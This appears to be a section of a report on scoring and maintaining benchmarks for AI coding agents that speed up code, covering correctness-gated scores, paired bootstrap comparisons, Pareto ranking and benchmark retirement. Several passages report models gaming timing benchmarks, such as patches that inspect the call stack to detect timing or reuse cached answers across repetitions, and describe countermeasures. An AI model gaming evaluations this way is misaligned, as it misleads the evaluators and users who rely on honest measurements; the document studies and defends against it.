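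A companion metric is useful if some realistic failure would change it but barely change the headline metric. A leaderboard gains little from showing both the median speedup ratio and the number of tasks above the expert's speed, because they put 26 of the 28 pairs of submissions in Chen and colleagues' data in the same order. The median and the official score order 9 of the 28 pairs differently.

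A benchmark whose headline metric is the share of tasks where the model matches the expert's speed would benefit from also reporting the share of patches that fail the tests. This separates broken patches from those that are only a little too slow. GPT-5 failed the tests on 18% of SWE-fficiency tasks and Gemini 3 Pro on 14%. Peak memory would reveal patches that gain speed by storing large tables. GSO's score adjusted for gaming adds a check that doesn't depend on timing, because an AI judge reads the patch.

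A program should also get credit for speed only if it is correct. Suppose a benchmark averages a correctness score of 0 or 1 with the speedup ratio. A correct program at 0.4 times the expert's speed gets (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7, while a program that returns wrong answers at twice the expert's speed gets (0 + 2)/2 = 1, so the incorrect program scores higher. If the score is instead the speedup ratio for correct programs and 0 for incorrect ones, the two programs get 0.4 and 0.

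The condition can cover more than test results. Some models wrote patches for SWE-fficiency that inspected the call stack, the record of which functions are running, to check whether the benchmark was timing them. Ma and colleagues now count a patch as incorrect if it adds such code. They also run each timing repetition in a separate process, so that a patch can't save an answer in one repetition and reuse it in the next.

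The developers also have to decide how a gamed attempt affects the score. Snorkel AI excludes such attempts and, by default, drops any task that a top model gamed without also producing a clean result. This removed 12 of 100 tasks when each model had one attempt, but 5 when each had three. The rule keeps the comparison even, but a model loses nothing if it games one attempt and then produces a clean result. Counting gamed attempts as failures would discourage gaming and keep all 100 tasks, but valid attempts that the detector wrongly flagged would also count as failures.

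### What to publish with the scores

The most useful thing to publish is a table with one row per attempt. Each row should give the task, the model, the attempt number, the test result and the runtimes of the old code, the model's code and the expert's code. With this data, anyone can try another threshold, average or floor without running a model again. Chen and colleagues could rescore GSO and SWE-fficiency because both had public results for each task. They had to leave SWE-Perf out of that analysis because it had no comparable public data.

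Stanford AIMS Lab stores GSO's results as passes and failures, which is enough to compare two models task by task but not to replot scores against thresholds. GSO's evaluation logs and transcripts came out in December 2025, seven months after the benchmark.

Chen and colleagues also recommend marking the tasks whose targets remain valid on several machines and showing how much each task contributes to the score. A line such as "the worst ten tasks account for 70% of this score" would have warned readers about the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

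Hardware, budget and attempts belong beside the score because they can change the ranking. Ma and colleagues tested three models in two scaffolds, OpenHands with no spending limit and SWE-agent with a limit of $1 per task:

| SWE-fficiency score | OpenHands | SWE-agent, $1 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.041 | 0.006 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.024 | 0.041 |

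The order reversed, but both the scaffold and the budget changed, so the results can't show which caused the reversal. A few expensive tasks may also explain part of the change. GPT-5 mini's score fell even though the share of tasks on which it beat the expert rose from 13% to 27%.

A full description of the conditions also includes how interrupted runs are scored. In its notes on DeepSWE, another test of coding agents, Epoch AI explains that timeouts count as failures, while errors by the company hosting the model don't count at all. Each configuration attempts the full set of tasks four times, and the data include its average cost and number of steps. Without such rules, two evaluators could run the same model on the same tasks and report different scores.

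### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

Separate error bars for two systems ignore the fact that both attempted the same tasks. A paired comparison uses the difference between the systems on each task. Suppose A and B get these speedup ratios:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
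| A − B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The ratios range from 0.20 to 1.00, so each mean has a standard error of about 0.13. If we treat the two means as independent, their difference of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.18, which is no evidence that A is better. But most of that error comes from variation in task difficulty, which affects both systems alike. The per-task differences in the last row range only from 0 to 0.10, and their mean has a standard error of 0.018, so the same gap is 2.7 standard errors.

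The paired bootstrap turns this idea into an interval without needing a formula for the error:

1. Draw six tasks at random, with repeats allowed. One draw might be tasks 3, 1, 6, 6, 2 and 4.
2. Score both systems on exactly those tasks and subtract. Here A averages 0.583 and B 0.542, a difference of 0.042.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the differences and keep the middle 95%.

In this example the interval runs from about 0.017 to 0.083, so it excludes zero. A and B tie only if all six draws are task 3 or task 6, which happens once in 729 times. Drawing tasks separately for A and B would give an interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.4. (Six tasks keep the arithmetic short, but they are far too few for a reliable interval.)

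The same steps work for a median, a threshold score or a harmonic mean, because only the calculation in step 2 changes. To account for tasks from the same codebase being related, step 1 can draw whole codebases instead of individual tasks, although SWE-fficiency has too few codebases for a precise interval.

How much pairing helps depends on the correlation r between the two systems' results across tasks. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

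$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

If both systems have the same standard error, pairing their results by task multiplies the standard error of the difference by $\sqrt{1-r}$, where $r$ is the correlation between their scores across tasks. A correlation of 0.5 lowers the standard error by 29%, as much as doubling the number of tasks would.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks, the standard error of the paired difference between two models' scores is about the same as that of one model's score. For two models near 30%, a paired comparison would then lower the gap needed for significance from 13 points to 9 on GSO and from 6 to 4 on SWE-fficiency. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so this may not hold for speed scores. Even if it does, the 1.4-point gap between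 GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro is far too small to be significant.

Repeated attempts can help even more. On HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang estimates that two models near 50% must differ by 11 points to be told apart in an unpaired test and by 8 in a paired one. Averaging many answers per problem in the paired test reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Once the comparison was paired, randomness in a model's answers usually caused more error than the choice of questions.

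A ranking also involves many comparisons at once. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalyzed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Nine models form 36 pairs, and after a correction for 36 comparisons, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbors in the ranking weren't significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, each more than two standard errors, so each would have passed the usual significance test on its own. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas couldn't run a paired test, which might have confirmed some of the gaps.

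Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two systems are equal. The unpaired 95% interval for Gemini 3 Pro's lead on SWE-fficiency runs from about −5 to +8 points, so the true difference could be large enough to matter to users. To claim a tie, an evaluator should state in advance what range of differences is negligible, then check that the whole interval lies within it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such limits and also compares two samples from the same model. If that comparison often shows a "significant" difference, something is wrong with the procedure.

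### Pareto comparison

A Pareto comparison ranks one system above another only if the first is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. It needs no weights, so nobody has to decide how much memory a second of runtime is worth.

In Snorkel AI's results, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 tied on tasks solved, and GPT-5.6 Sol cost the least. A buyer who cares only about tasks solved and cost can drop the two Claude models from the list. MiniMax M3 solved fewer tasks at a much lower cost, so these two metrics alone can't rank it against GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding reliability as a third metric puts Claude Fable 5 back on the list, because it is more reliable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

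Each additional metric makes it less likely that one system wins on all of them. If two systems are equally good and chance decides each of m independent metrics, one of them wins on all m with probability $2^{1-m}$. That is 50% for two metrics, 12.5% for four and about 3% for six. Real metrics are correlated, so the method usually ranks a larger share of pairs than this. On the four metrics in the opening table, it leaves 11 of the 28 pairs of submissions in Chen and colleagues' data unranked, including the pair of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

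A strict Pareto comparison can still shorten the list of systems. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both beat Gemini 3 Pro on all four metrics. No system beats GPT-5 on all four, but only because its official score of 0.157 is slightly above Claude Opus 4.6's 0.155. Claude Opus 4.6 leads on the other three. The comparison treats a gap of 0.002 the same as a gap of 0.2, so noise can keep a weaker system on the list.

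The remedy is to set a tolerance for each metric beforehand and count any smaller gap between systems as a tie. GPT-5 would then drop off the list. Leaving out near-duplicate metrics also helps, because they make a system's lucky results look like independent strengths.

### When to change or retire a benchmark

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that developers write rules for revising and retiring a benchmark when they design it. Otherwise, a later change may look like an attempt to help or hurt a particular model. These rules would suit a benchmark of fast code:

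| What the results show | Change | Old scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most patches pass the threshold, but their speeds still differ | Raise the threshold | Recalculate from the runtimes |
| Honest patches beat the reference solution on most tasks | Use the fastest verified patch as the reference | Recalculate from the runtimes |
| Gaps that matter are smaller than the error, or few tasks are near the systems' level | Add tasks | Run older models on the new tasks |
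| The best systems are near the effective ceiling, or models have seen the solutions | Retire the benchmark | Keep as an archive |

A high saturation index can prompt a review, but someone still has to look at the failed tasks to choose among these changes.

The GSO site already plots scores at other thresholds, but the default is still 95%, which makes sense while the best systems fail more than half of the tasks.

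The clearest precedent for replacing a reference is SOL-ExecBench, whose developers adopted AI-written kernels as the new baseline. For repository benchmarks, Chen and colleagues recommend stronger targets but don't describe a case where a reference was replaced. Scores are easy to recompute if the runtimes are public. Suppose the expert's code takes 2 seconds and a new reference takes 1.6. A model's patch that also takes 2 seconds drops from a ratio of 1 to 0.8 and no longer passes at GSO's threshold. Maintainers should time the new reference on several machines before switching, since one unusually fast measurement could make the target impossible to reach.

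Adding tasks is the most expensive change. FrontierSWE now has 34 tasks, each run five times for up to 20 hours, so testing one model can take 3,400 hours of running time. Ten more tasks would add as many as 1,000 hours per model. After its July update, Snorkel AI advised others against trying the same thing.

SWE-bench Verified is a good precedent for retiring a benchmark. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, has archived its leaderboard for the benchmark and kept the old results. On September 1, 2026, the top three models scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. The first and third models were four tasks apart, which is about 0.7 standard errors in an unpaired test.

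Maintainers should audit a replacement benchmark before they give up the old one, and run both for a while. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the center's dashboard is moving to SWE-Bench Pro, the usual successor, which covers four programming languages instead of one. OpenAI later stopped recommending SWE-Bench Pro because so many of its tasks were broken.

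### Keeping old and new scores comparable

Replacing tasks in a benchmark can make progress look like decline. Suppose version 1 has 100 tasks, and version 2 replaces the 40 easiest with 40 harder ones. Model A solved 70 tasks in version 1, including all 40 of the easiest. Model B solves 60 tasks in version 2, 42 old and 18 new. The headline score falls from 70% to 60%, even though B solves 42 of the 60 shared tasks and A solved only 30.

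Keeping some tasks the same across versions of a benchmark also allows paired comparisons, in which both models are scored on the same tasks. Wang compares unpaired results to scores from two years' exams, where the student with the higher mark may have had easier questions. Every comparison across versions has this problem if the versions share no tasks. If they do share some, the comparison is more precise the more tasks they share. By Wang's rule, two models that score near 30% must differ by about 4 points on 498 shared tasks for the difference to be distinguishable from noise, by 6 points on 250 and by 9 points on 100.

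Overlap has a drawback, because the shared tasks are also the ones that newer models are most likely to have seen in training. To check for this, maintainers can run several older models on the new version. If a new model's lead over them is much larger on the old tasks than on the new ones, it may have memorized some answers. (The lead could also differ because the new tasks are harder or test different skills.)

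If the maintainers of a fast-code benchmark keep each model's patches, they can time them again on new hardware or against a new reference, even after a company has withdrawn the model. New tasks require the model itself, so maintainers need to run older models on a new version of the benchmark while those models are still available.
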